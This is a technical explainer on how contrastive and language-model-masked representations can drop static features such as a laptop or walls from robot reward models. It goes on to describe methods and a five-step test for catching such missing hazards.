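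Each state s = (c, x) consists of a context c, which stays constant throughout an episode, and a part x, which changes. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, c includes the walls and x includes the positions of the player and boxes. Suppose the score is u(c, c′) + v(x, x′), where u measures how well the contexts match and v measures how well the changing parts match.

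If every negative comes from a different maze than the positive, the maze alone identifies the positive. With one positive and 511 negatives, an encoder that stores nothing has a loss of log 512, or 6.24. An encoder that stores only the maze, and scores each negative 10 lower than the positive, has a loss of log(1 + 511e⁻¹⁰), or 0.02, so also learning where the player is would barely reduce the loss.

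If every negative comes from the same episode, all 512 scores contain the same term u(c, c), where c is the maze. The factor exp u(c, c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A representation that stores only the maze therefore leaves the loss at ln 512 ≈ 6.24, the same as guessing uniformly, and only storing information about x can lower it. Features shared by both options cancel out of preference comparisons in the same way.

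Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, use this cancellation to remove context on purpose. They show that with negatives from the same context, the objective is a lower bound on

I(S; S₊ | C) = I(S; S₊) − I(S₊; C),

where S is the current state, S₊ a later one and C the context. The equation holds when the current state already shows the whole context. Ordinary time-contrastive learning maximizes the first term on the right. The second is the information that the later state carries about the context, and the new objective subtracts it.

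The practical method, CRTR, draws two pairs of frames from each episode in a batch. In a batch of 512 pairs, each anchor then has one negative from its own episode and 510 from others. An encoder that stores only the maze has a loss of about 0.70 and can reduce it only by learning how the state changes. The maze still helps reject the other 510 negatives, but it helps less once the encoder has learned the positions of the player and boxes, since these usually differ between puzzles too. Using only negatives from the same episode made performance worse.

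### When dropping the walls is harmless

Ziarko and colleagues tested CRTR on five puzzles, using distance in the representation to guide the search for solutions. In Sokoban, the standard method soon distinguished positives from negatives with almost perfect accuracy, but its distances correlated poorly with the number of moves between states. CRTR's distances correlated much better, and it solved more puzzles within the same search budget.

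CRTR also helped where no context is strictly constant. When the solver always moved to the neighboring state predicted to be closest to the goal, its Rubik's Cube solutions averaged 449 moves with CRTR and 1,830 with the standard method. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, the rank correlation between predicted distance and time rose from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9.

Dropping the walls in Sokoban does little harm because the solver uses the exact rules of the game, so it never tries a move through a wall. Ziarko and colleagues also count the marked squares as context, although those squares define the goal. The solver can still locate them because it receives a picture of the solved board, where the boxes are on the marked squares.

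The encoder probably keeps some information about the walls too, because the cancellation removes only the part of the score that depends on c alone. If a wall increases the path between two squares from two moves to twelve, it changes how far apart those positions are in time, so storing it still reduces the loss.

Now suppose some squares are hot and the player should avoid them. The rules allow the player to cross them, the solved board looks the same afterwards, and the heat doesn't change how long any route takes, so nothing in the system would stop the player from crossing them.

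The training data can change this if the people or programs that produced the episodes walked around the hot squares. Those detours would take longer, so the encoder could learn larger distances across the hot squares. Random play would not have this effect, and neither would careful play in which the hot squares were never in the way.

### VIP: distance to a goal image as the reward

The VIP model, which gave credit for the right arm motions when a robot missed the microwave handle, turns a time-contrastive representation into a reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained it on about 72,000 short clips of people doing everyday tasks. The user supplies a goal image g, and each step earns the reduction in distance to it:

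R = ‖φ(before) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(after) − φ(g)‖.

Training pulls the embeddings of a clip's first and last frames together and orders the frames between them by time. For each clip, the negatives are one pair of neighboring frames from the middle of that clip and three pairs from other clips. A glass that stays on the counter throughout a clip does not help order its frames, so any training pressure to encode the glass comes mainly from the frames of other clips.

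VIP worked better as a reward for robots than earlier representations. In a simulated kitchen, a planner using VIP completed about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more action sequences. With competing representations, trying more sequences often lowered success, because the planner found ways to raise the reward without doing the task. On a physical arm, Ma and colleagues trained policies on about 20 demonstrations, using VIP to give more weight to the steps that made progress. These policies folded a towel in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten for policies that imitated all steps equally. The success criteria concerned only the target object, such as whether the top half of the towel covered the bottom half, so a trial would still count as a success if the arm knocked over a cup on the way.

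The reward has a further problem with hazards, which a better encoder would not solve. When the rewards for successive steps are added up, the distances in between cancel, leaving

total reward = starting distance − final distance.

Suppose the mug robot starts at a distance of 8 and finishes at 0. It earns 8 on both the direct path across the laptop and the detour, because the laptop looks the same at the end of each. With a discount of 0.98 per step and steady progress, the direct path earns 7.32 in 10 steps and the detour earns 7.04 in 14, so the reward favors crossing the laptop. Even an encoder that recorded the laptop perfectly would not change the undiscounted totals.

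A broken glass is different because it is still broken in the final frame. If the goal image shows the glass standing, breaking it increases the final distance and reduces the robot's reward, but only if the encoder represents the glass.

There is also a good reason to drop static features from a reward based on distance to a goal image. Suppose the laptop has moved since someone took the goal photograph, and the encoder represents task progress and the laptop's position in perpendicular directions. The task distance falls from 4 to 0 during the episode, while the laptop mismatch stays at 3. The overall distance falls from √(4² + 3²) = 5 to 3, so completing the task earns 2 instead of 4. Keeping the laptop in the encoding weakens the reward for progress without adding any penalty for crossing the laptop. A designer who uses this reward therefore needs a separate hazard term, computed at every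 step from an input that still contains the hazard.

### Storing static appearance separately

A training method can also keep both constant and changing features by encoding them separately. *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one encoder for motion and another for static appearance, using videos of people handling objects. The motion encoder learns to distinguish nearby frames from distant ones over several time spans, with other videos as additional negatives.

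The static encoder needs different negatives. Every frame in a video has the same background, so none of them can serve as a negative. Frames from other videos are unsuitable too, because the episodes of a robot task usually share one background. Wang and colleagues therefore make their own negatives:

1. Measure how much each pixel changes over time, and use this to build a mask M that keeps the changing pixels.

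2. Replace the remaining pixels with a photograph of another place, giving M ⊙ frame + (1 − M) ⊙ photograph.

3. Train the static encoder to give two original frames from one video similar outputs, and to give the altered versions different ones.

The motion mask here marks what the encoder is not allowed to rely on, the reverse of its usual role. A decoder then uses the static outputs, averaged over the video, to help reconstruct each frame.

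After this pre-training, policies learned faster and performed better on simulated control, manipulation and driving tasks than with earlier pre-training methods. Wang and colleagues tested removing the motion part or the static part on three tasks, and either removal lowered performance. These policies trained on the true task reward, so the experiments show that separate static features help policy learning, but do not test whether a learned reward would respond to a static hazard.

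In the world model that Wang and colleagues build on, the static output goes to the image decoder, while the reward predictor receives only the changing state. A laptop stored in the static output would not affect the predicted reward unless the changing state also contained it. To make the reward depend on static features, a designer would have to connect the static output to the reward model.

The negatives are also very easy to tell apart. Replacing the whole background with a photograph of a forest changes so much that the encoder can distinguish the images without encoding a laptop, just as the Sokoban encoder could identify a maze without encoding the player. Image reconstruction adds some pressure to keep the laptop, but Wang and colleagues note that it favors whatever covers many pixels. A better negative for retaining the laptop would be the same desk with only the laptop moved or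 removed, because the encoder could then lower its loss only by encoding the laptop.

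## Masks written by a language model, and hard versus soft masking

The training objectives in the previous section drop features as a side effect, but a language model can select them explicitly. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", it marks which inputs matter, and these marks form a mask. Unlike an engineer's object list, this mask can change with every instruction. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, tests this approach most directly on a reward model and also compares hard and soft masks.

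### How Masked IRL works

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee over a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Nineteen numbers describe the scene at each moment.

| Part of the state | Numbers | Changes during an episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 3 | Yes |
| Gripper rotation | 9 | Yes |
| Person's position | 3 | No |
| Laptop's position | 3 | No |
| Table height | 1 | No |

The last seven numbers are static within an episode, so a motion mask would drop them all. Masked IRL decides by instruction instead:

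1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. For "Stay away from the laptop", a good mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

2. A single reward model handles every instruction. It converts the instruction into factors that scale and shift each state variable, and a small network computes the reward r from the result.

3. Training minimizes L + λ · P, where L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the noisily rational model. The penalty P is the average over demonstrations of

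Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with ε added to entry j) − r(s)|, summed over states s and entries j,

where ε is random noise, uniform between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − mⱼ limits the penalty to entries that the mask ignores. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the physical robot.

The simulated users cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each user wanted more of a feature, wanted less of it, or was indifferent. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who is indifferent to everything. The trajectories came from 20 object arrangements, with 10 pairs of start and goal positions per arrangement and five trajectories per pair. The reward model trained on 40 preferences and then briefly on 30 new ones. The researchers measured how often it picked the better of two unseen trajectories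 in new object arrangements.

With perfect masks, taken from the simulated user's true preference, both the soft mask and a hard mask, which sets the ignored entries to zero, beat a model that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, the soft mask still matched or beat the unmasked model, but the hard mask did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. To match the soft mask, the hard mask needed up to 33% more demonstrations and the unmasked model 4.7 times as many.

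For the physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences and 12 object arrangements. Each learned reward then picked a trajectory from a test set, and the researchers measured its regret against the best one available. Compared with the unmasked model, soft masking cut regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with generated ones, so mask errors removed about a quarter of the improvement. The soft mask also made the reward less sensitive to noise in irrelevant variables, but this is weaker evidence because training penalizes almost the same thing.

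### Why hard masks need to be right

A perfect mask passes the aliasing test because it removes only variables that the user's reward doesn't depend on. Deleting them loses no information about the reward and leaves the model less to learn. If a hard mask wrongly drops the laptop's position, the model has to average over scenes with and without the laptop under the mug's path. More demonstrations only make that average more precise, which fits the finding that the hard mask fell further behind as data accumulated. A soft mask keeps the laptop's position in the input, so the demonstrations can counteract the mask.

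When the inputs are coordinates, zero is also a real position, so zeroing them with a hard mask moves the laptop to the origin instead of removing it. Because one network handles all the instructions, its input may place the laptop at the origin under one instruction and in its true position under the next.

Small omissions from a mask matter because a distance depends on several numbers. An example mask in the appendix of *Masked IRL* keeps the table's height but drops the gripper's. If it were used as a hard mask, the reward model could not compute the mug's distance from the table, even though the mask appears to include the table.

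### Precision, recall and the missing hazard

Precision is the share of variables kept by the mask that are truly relevant. Recall is the share of truly relevant variables that the mask keeps. F1 combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Hwang and colleagues measured all three with clear instructions and with ambiguous ones, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". They also tested the ambiguous instructions after GPT-5 had clarified them. GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrote the instruction to explain the difference. If the arm had swung wide of the laptop, "Stay away" became "Stay away from the laptop". The figures include standard errors over five runs.

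| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 ± 0.003 | 0.910 ± 0.009 | 0.670 ± 0.005 |
| Clarified | 0.705 ± 0.001 | 0.882 ± 0.024 | 0.783 ± 0.009 |
| Clear | 0.789 ± 0.017 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.882 ± 0.010 |

According to the paper's caption, clarification improved all the metrics, but the recall estimate fell by 0.028. The standard error of that difference is about 0.026 if the runs are independent, so the drop could be noise, but the data give no sign that recall rose. The gap of 0.118 between clarified and clear instructions is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

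When a task involves a hazard, a mask's recall matters more than its precision. Low precision leaves distractors in the input, which the model can learn to ignore with more data, but low recall hides features that the reward depends on. For example, a reward for keeping the robot away from a laptop depends on four numbers, the horizontal coordinates of the gripper and the laptop, and a mask with low recall could hide some of them. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it obscures this difference.

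| Mask | Precision | Recall | F1 | Can the reward locate the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four numbers and four distractors | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Keeps three of the four and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | No |

F1 favors the mask that loses the laptop.

With a recall of 0.882, a mask would keep all four numbers only 61% of the time (0.882⁴) if omissions were independent. Omissions probably come in groups, such as all of the laptop's coordinates at once, which would make faulty masks rarer but each one more damaging.

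An ambiguous instruction leads to a broad mask that keeps many irrelevant variables. Clarifying the instruction narrows the mask, but if the clarification names the wrong object, the mask removes the right one. The clarified instructions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. The reward models still benefited from clarification, and combining soft masks with clarified instructions gave the best results on new preferences. For that test, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, a choice that requires knowing the right answers.

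Language models can give different masks for the same prompt, so a designer can raise recall by running the prompt several times and keeping every variable that any run keeps. Precision will fall, and the method won't recover a variable that every run omits.

### What a soft mask does to a linear reward

How hard do the demonstrations have to push to override a soft mask? The answer is exact for a linear reward,

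r(s) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d.

Adding ε to entry j changes this reward by wⱼε. The noise is never negative and averages ½, so the expected size of the change is |wⱼ|/2. For each state, the mask therefore adds

(λ/2) · Σ |wⱼ|, summed over the ignored entries j,

to the training loss. This is the penalty of the lasso, a method for selecting variables that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Its pull toward zero is equally strong however small the weight already is. If the data pull away from zero with a force below λ/2, the best weight is exactly zero, and the soft mask has deleted the feature.

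In the mug and laptop example, the laptop's raw coordinates are no use to a linear reward because they are the same for every path in a scene and cancel out. So let the feature be 1 when the mug is over the laptop and 0 otherwise, with a true penalty of 5. Apart from the laptop, the direct path is worth 0.8 more than the detour, as before. Suppose that the mask wrongly ignores the feature, that the laptop is always in the way, and that training averages the mask penalty over the states in each demonstration.

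Without a laptop penalty, the model predicts that people take the direct path 69% of the time, but the demonstrators take it 1.5% of the time. The difference between these rates, 0.675, is the pull of the data at a weight of zero. Training stops increasing the penalty when the model's rate is still λ/2 above the demonstrators' rate.

| λ | Learned penalty for crossing the laptop | Path the robot takes |
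|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 3.47 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | Detour |
| 1 | 0.74 | Over the laptop |
| 1.35 or more | 0 | Over the laptop |

The robot starts crossing the laptop at a λ of about 0.97, before the weight reaches zero, because the learned penalty has fallen below the 0.8 the robot gains from the shortcut. At a λ of 0.5, the robot still avoids the laptop, but the learned penalty is barely a third of the true one. On a different desk, where the detour lowered the reward by 2 points, the robot would carry the mug over the laptop.

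The threshold also depends on how often the demonstrations involve the hazard. If the laptop is in the way in only 10% of them, the pull falls to 0.0675, and the weight is zero for any λ of 0.135 or more. If the laptop is never in the way, there is no pull, and any positive λ removes the feature. Soft masks therefore protect less against errors about hazards that are rarer in the demonstrations.

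The values of λ in *Masked IRL* can't be compared directly with those in this example. The printed formula sums the penalty over all the states in a demonstration, which would make it about 14 times as strong on the 14-step detour. It also sums the demonstration term over the dataset but averages the mask term, so the mask would matter less as demonstrations were added, though code often averages both. In addition, *Masked IRL*'s reward model is a network, so its sensitivity to an ignored input needn't reach exactly zero. Anyone using this method can calibrate λ by masking a feature known to matter and finding the value at which the reward model loses it.

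Squaring the change in reward, instead of taking its absolute value, would keep the weight above zero whenever the data support a positive weight at all, but the weight could still be too small to change what the robot does. In the laptop example with a λ of 10, the learned penalty would be about 0.1, and the robot would still cross.

### What speakers leave out

The perfect recall for clear instructions means that the masks kept everything needed for the preference in the instruction. It doesn't show that they kept everything a person would care about, because the simulated users in *Masked IRL* are indifferent to anything outside their stated preference. If one of them wants the mug close to the table and doesn't mention the laptop, a mask that drops the laptop is correct, and a trajectory that passes over the laptop is not penalized.

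People leave things out of a request either because they don't matter or because they matter so obviously that nobody thinks to mention them. Someone who asks for coffee doesn't add that it shouldn't be spilled on the keyboard. Static hazards are especially easy to leave out, because they were there before the conversation started and both parties can see them.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mask a policy's input. GPT-4 classified each type of object as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction, and the mask set everything in the image except the relevant objects to zero. In simulated tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies that imitated the demonstrations from masked images succeeded more often than policies that used the full images. Some tasks involved obstacles, but the instructions named them, as in "sweep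 the block without touching the pan".

A follow-up study, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), addresses preferences the user doesn't state. In its example, a user asks a robot to throw away a can and would like it to avoid electronics on the way. The instruction doesn't mention electronics, so the mask leaves out the drill and the laptop on the floor. The method looks for two demonstrations that differ noticeably even though their starting scenes look the same after masking. Something the mask removed must have caused the difference, so a language model proposes hidden preferences that could explain it and gives each a probability. If no explanation stands out, the robot asks the user.

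In nine simulated scenarios, this tended to give better policies than masks based on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. On a physical robot, demonstrations of walking around a drill were enough for the policy to avoid a laptop that was absent from its training. The check works only if the person reacted to a hazard in some demonstrations and not in others. The relevant object appeared in half of the simulated demonstrations for each task. If a laptop had sat in the same place in every demonstration, there would have been no difference to detect.

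The mask also depends on how the prompt is worded. Merker and colleagues asked their language model about the whole task, and it kept the laptop. Asking what one instruction refers to is likely to produce a much narrower answer. Even a broad question recovers only common concerns. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that their method works only when the language model's assumptions match what the user wants.

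A simple safeguard is to separate hazards from preferences. The designer lists the inputs needed to detect each known hazard and sets their mask entries to 1 for every instruction. This lowers precision and takes more data, but it keeps the laptop from being masked out when the instruction is about the table.

### Letting people correct a mask

The most direct way to correct a mask is to show it to people. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues had 18 participants edit GPT-4's list of relevant features, which took much less time than writing one from scratch. Policies based on the edited lists were about as good as those based on the unedited lists, so there was little to fix in these tasks. Editing works when people notice that an object is missing, but an omission is easy to overlook in a long list of kept items. In a separate study by Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 12 participants considered describing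 a preference in a sentence much less effort than editing the list.

A policy can also receive the original image alongside the masked one, much as MOREL's second network preserves static objects. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this on four tasks with changed textures or added distractors. Policies given both images or only the masked one performed better than policies trained by ordinary imitation.

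#### Corrections in words

A user can also correct a robot after it has done something wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses each spoken or typed correction to edit the features of a linear reward. Suppose the reward has features for the goal and a fridge, and the user says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A language model adds a feature for the stove, broadens it to cover all heat sources, and removes the irrelevant fridge feature. FLEX then sets the weights from demonstrations.

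One method in the experiments prompts a language model for an exhaustive list of features and then masks the irrelevant ones. On a scale from 0 (worst possible behavior) to 1 (best), it scored 1.00 when the only problem was an extra feature and 0.43 when the stove was also missing from the initial features. FLEX scored 1.00 in both cases. When FLEX's masking and adding steps were run separately on 105 trials, the masking step made the wrong edit 4 times and the adding step 9 times.

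FLEX removes features completely, as a hard mask does, but a later correction can add them back, so its errors can be fixed if someone notices the robot misbehaving. If a missing feature leads the robot to carry a closed cup over a laptop once, that may be acceptable. When even one mistake would be too harmful, people need to watch the planned motion in simulation first, as the 12 participants in the FLEX user study did.

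People don't always know which words would help. ALGAE, a method by Peng, Li and colleagues, prompts a language model with a demonstration and the robot's best attempt to find the feature that best explains the difference between them. The language model writes code to compute that feature, reward learning assigns it a weight, and the process repeats until the robot's attempts match the demonstrations. When the researchers moved the laptop to a new place, the resulting reward scored 0.93 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.38 for a reward learned from the full state. For distance from a person, it scored only 0.53, no better than a reward that the language model wrote on its own. The experiments used the true features to decide when the attempts matched, but in practice a person would have to make that judgment.

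Reasons attached to preferences are another source of correction, and they carry the same risk as instructions. ReCouPLe (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues) has two versions. One pushes the part of the reward unrelated to the stated reason to be equal for both executions. If someone prefers an execution "because it is faster" and it also spares a glass, this version discourages the model from learning about the glass. The other version only pushes the stated reason to account for more of the preference than the rest of the reward does, so the glass keeps some influence.

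#### Teaching a feature without naming it

Some features are hard to put into words, such as how close is too close. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have a person guide the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop out to the side. A network learns a feature whose value falls along each of these traces, and the reward includes this feature with a weight. *SIRL* (2023) instead learns features from people's judgments of which trajectories are similar.

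Teaching a robot about a hazard this way requires first putting it in the hazardous state. Ngui and colleagues avoid the danger by collecting traces in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over the laptop. They also wanted the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, but the original method's input doesn't include whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. More traces would not fix this, because traces can add a missing feature to the reward only if the input contains the information needed to compute it.

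#### Asking about the difference between two trajectories

Comparing trajectories takes less work from people than guiding an arm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, sort features into three groups and give each a different prior on its weight:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, the prior keeps what they taught.

- For features that the demonstrations taught poorly, the prior is flat, so the answers to the robot's questions determine the weight.

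- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, the prior concentrates near zero, more tightly the more likely the feature is to be irrelevant.

The third prior is a graded soft mask with a squared penalty. The robot then shows two trajectories and asks which is better. It chooses the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and these pairs tend to differ in the poorly taught features. In simulation, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. In a study with 12 participants, learning also improved when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, and people found the questions easier to answer. The study gave the robot the correct grouping, so it did not test what happens when the language model marks an important feature as irrelevant.

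The method's equations suggest that such a mistake would be hard to undo. If the language model puts the laptop in the irrelevant group, the robot starts out confident that the laptop's weight is near zero, so it is unlikely to choose a pair of trajectories that differ in distance from the laptop. Naming the uncertain feature makes the mistake worse, because the learner then assumes that people judged the trajectories by that feature alone and drops all the others from the calculation. If someone rejected a trajectory because it crosses the laptop, the learner would attribute the rejection to, say, distance from the person. The soft mask would have become a hard one, since no answer could restore the laptop's weight.

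The results in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) are somewhat encouraging for priors that data can override. Its statistical method uses importance scores from a language model to set how likely each feature is to enter a model, and it held up even when the scores were misleading. The method was not built for robot rewards, and it still needs data in which the feature makes a difference. To get such data for a laptop, the robot could reserve a few questions for features that the language model dismissed, show people pairs of trajectories that differ only in whether the mug passes over the laptop, and let them answer without telling them what to look at.

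## Testing a reward model for missing static features

The direct way to test whether a reward model has lost a feature is to change that feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward responds correctly. Held-out accuracy and saliency maps don't reliably reveal the loss. The test has five steps and works with or without a mask.

### Step 1: Turn the list into predictions

The test starts from the list of static features that the reward must respond to. Each entry needs a prediction of which event should change the reward, in which direction, and by at least how much. For the laptop, the prediction could be that carrying the mug over it lowers the reward by more than the 0.8 points the shortcut saves.

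*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot policies, has a good format for rules. One rule is that a jar must stay on the table until its hinge is closed, because lifting an open jar would spill the contents. The benchmark also writes this rule as a logical formula, in which the jar stays on its support until it is closed, never drops, and always stays upright. A simulator can check such a formula at every step, so it is clear whether an execution broke the rule. Weak policies mostly broke the rules at first contact and stronger ones in the middle of the task, so the test executions should include violations at both points.

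### Step 2: Build pairs that differ in one feature

Each test uses two robot motions, such as the direct path across the desk and the detour. The motions stay the same while one feature of the scene changes.

| Change to the scene | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Put a laptop under the direct path | The direct path loses ground to the detour |
| Move the laptop from the direct path to the detour | The detour loses ground to the direct path |
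| Take the laptop away | The direct path regains its lead |
| Move the delivery point from the left shelf to the right one | The motion that ends at the right shelf takes the lead |
| Move a glass 5 cm closer, so that the same elbow movement tips it over | The motion that tips the glass loses ground |
| Move an apple that has no bearing on the task | No change |

The apple is a control. If moving it changes the reward as much as moving the laptop does, the model may be reacting to any change in the picture.

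A tester can keep a physical arm's motion constant by replaying it twice, and move the laptop between replays. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used replay to record some of their failures. They guided the arm by hand, put the objects back exactly where they had started, and replayed the motion for the camera. A simulator is better for anything dangerous or bolted down.

Image editing is a third option. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) uses it to create failure examples for training. One type of edit replaces the object in front of the gripper with a different-looking one and moves the original to a plausible place nearby, without changing the robot's pose or the stage of the task. Edits can leave visible traces, so the control images need an edit too.

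A tester can sometimes change the goal by changing the instruction and leaving the scene as it is. Luo and colleagues tested Robometer this way, and it still scored executions that opened the middle drawer higher when the instruction was to open the upper one.

### Step 3: Compare margins within each scene

The change in one execution's score when the laptop appears can overstate or understate the laptop's effect. Adding the same constant to both scores in a comparison doesn't change how well they fit the preference data. If people only compared executions in the same scene, the change in score therefore combines the laptop's effect with an arbitrary constant.

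The difference between two motions in the same scene doesn't have this problem, because the constant cancels:

margin = R(direct path) − R(detour)

effect of the laptop = margin with the laptop under the direct path − margin without it.

In the mug example, the detour has a true reward of 7.2 whether or not there is a laptop under the direct path. Adding the laptop therefore lowers the direct path's true margin over the detour from 0.8 to −4.2. The table compares the true reward with three invented reward models.

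| Reward | Direct path, clear desk | Direct path, laptop under it | Change in score | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Ignores the laptop | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, but adds 6 to every execution when the laptop is there | 8 | 9 | +1 | −5 |
| Subtracts 5 from every execution when the laptop is there | 8 | 3 | −5 | 0 |

The model in the last row would pass a test based on raw scores, but it still ranks the direct path above the detour, so the robot would carry the mug over the laptop. The model that adds 6 would fail the same test even though it trains the right behavior.

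*DynaCF* (2026) uses a similar margin for language reward models and counts how often the preferred answer no longer scores higher after an edit. Its edits change only style, so the margin should not change, and the method records the absolute size of any change. For a hazard, the margin should move in one direction, so the tester has to record the sign of the change as well. A placement counts as a miss if the model ranks crossing the hazard at least as high as avoiding it.

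The test also has to measure the score that training will use. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can score execution A higher than B and then choose B in a direct comparison. The two outputs agreed 57% of the time for RoboReward-4B, an open robot reward model, and 68% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers' own model reached 72% after training designed to reduce such conflicts. Results from direct comparisons would therefore be weak evidence about a policy trained on the scores.

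### Step 4: Use new layouts, and enough of them

A reward model can pass every test in the training room by memorizing where things are, much as the Riverraid agents memorized the river. The tester should therefore build the pairs from layouts not seen in training, drawn at random from a written description of where the robot will work, such as "anywhere on the desk, at any angle, lid open or closed".

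Let p be the probability that the reward model misses the hazard in a random placement. The probability of no misses in 60 independent placements is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

So 60 clean placements leave open a miss rate of about 5%. A handy approximation for n clean placements is 3/n.

| Independent placements | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
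|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to someone who films ten similar motions in each of six layouts. If the model's response depends mainly on the layout, those 60 videos are closer to six independent tests. Each feature also needs its own 60 placements, because a model that handles laptops may still ignore table edges. If a miss leads to retraining, the next test needs new placements.

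A 5% miss rate may still be far too high. If a laptop is in the way on 200 trips a day, the reward would favor crossing it on ten of them. The test can also fail to detect smaller miss rates, since a model that misses 2% of placements has a 30% chance of passing all 60.

A reward model that passes the test shouldn't be rejected yet, but it may still train a poor policy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared offline scores with the success of policies trained on a real robot, for 15 combinations of reward and task. The correlation was 0.40 for ranking executions and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The one clearly broken reward, unmodified Robometer on cup stacking, could still be identified from its offline scores.

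### Step 5: Check what the representation contains

If the model fails, a probe can help show whether the laptop's position reached the part that computes the reward. The tester freezes the reward model, records its internal activations z for many images, and trains a small linear model to predict the laptop's position from z. The laptop has to move between images, because otherwise the probe could infer its position from the room.

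A successful probe does not show that the reward uses the position. Suppose z contains two numbers, task progress and the laptop's position, and the reward is

r = 1 × progress + 0 × laptop.

The probe reads the laptop's position perfectly, and moving the laptop never changes the reward.

Probes can also find information in real networks that the networks don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes on language models did about equally well whether or not the training task required the property being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that counted objects. In the middle layers, a probe could read a fairly accurate count from the token used for the final answer, but replacing that token's activations there did not change the answer. In early layers, activations affected the answer even though a probe could not read the count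 from them.

For robots, the evidence comes from policies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that probes on two robot policies identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, even though the policies did not reliably go for that object. But *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robots succeeded more often on instructions whose target was easier to decode. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation, but it suggests that decodability has some value as a warning sign.

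*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) separates three claims that people often run together, and each has a version for the laptop:

- Weak decodability: the probe works on new images from the same setting.

- Strong decodability: the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone edits the scene, for example by moving the laptop to a part of the desk where it has never been.

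- Steerability: changing the activations that encode the laptop changes the model's output, here the reward.

Only steerability is evidence of whether the reward uses the feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a related test, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether behavior changes. Removal can also damage other information, so the test needs a control that removes random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random removal hurt the main task more than the original method's targeted removal did. This did not happen with newer removal methods.

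The probe is mainly useful for choosing a repair. If the reward model fails on the pairs but the probe can decode the laptop, adding training comparisons in which the laptop moves may be enough. If even a more flexible probe can't decode the laptop, the designer probably has to change the mask, the encoder or the camera.

### Three reward models against human rankings

Published tests of robot reward models rarely isolate one static feature, but they show how these models treat runs that look productive and break a rule. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three models with human judgments from RoboArena, where evaluators at many sites run several robot policies on the same task from similar starting positions and score each run from 0 to 100. The comparison covered 723 tasks with two to six runs each.

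All three models score a robot's video against a written instruction:

- ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations, with altered versions of them as artificial failures.

- GVL asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to rate the frames of a video in shuffled order.

- Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on progress labels. It sees three camera views and an image of the goal.

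Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over a run and counted the pairs of runs that the model ranked in the opposite order from the human.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Pairs ranked against the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 23–28% |
| Reorient an object | 68 | Roughly 35–40% |
| Pour | 30 | Roughly 35–40% |
| Use a tool | 47 | 38–48% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, which counts any difference between two human scores as a preference, so a gap of 2 points weighs as much as a gap of 100. Adding up rewards can also favor longer videos when each frame earns a positive reward. Neither problem obviously explains why agreement is so much lower on tool use than on pick and place.

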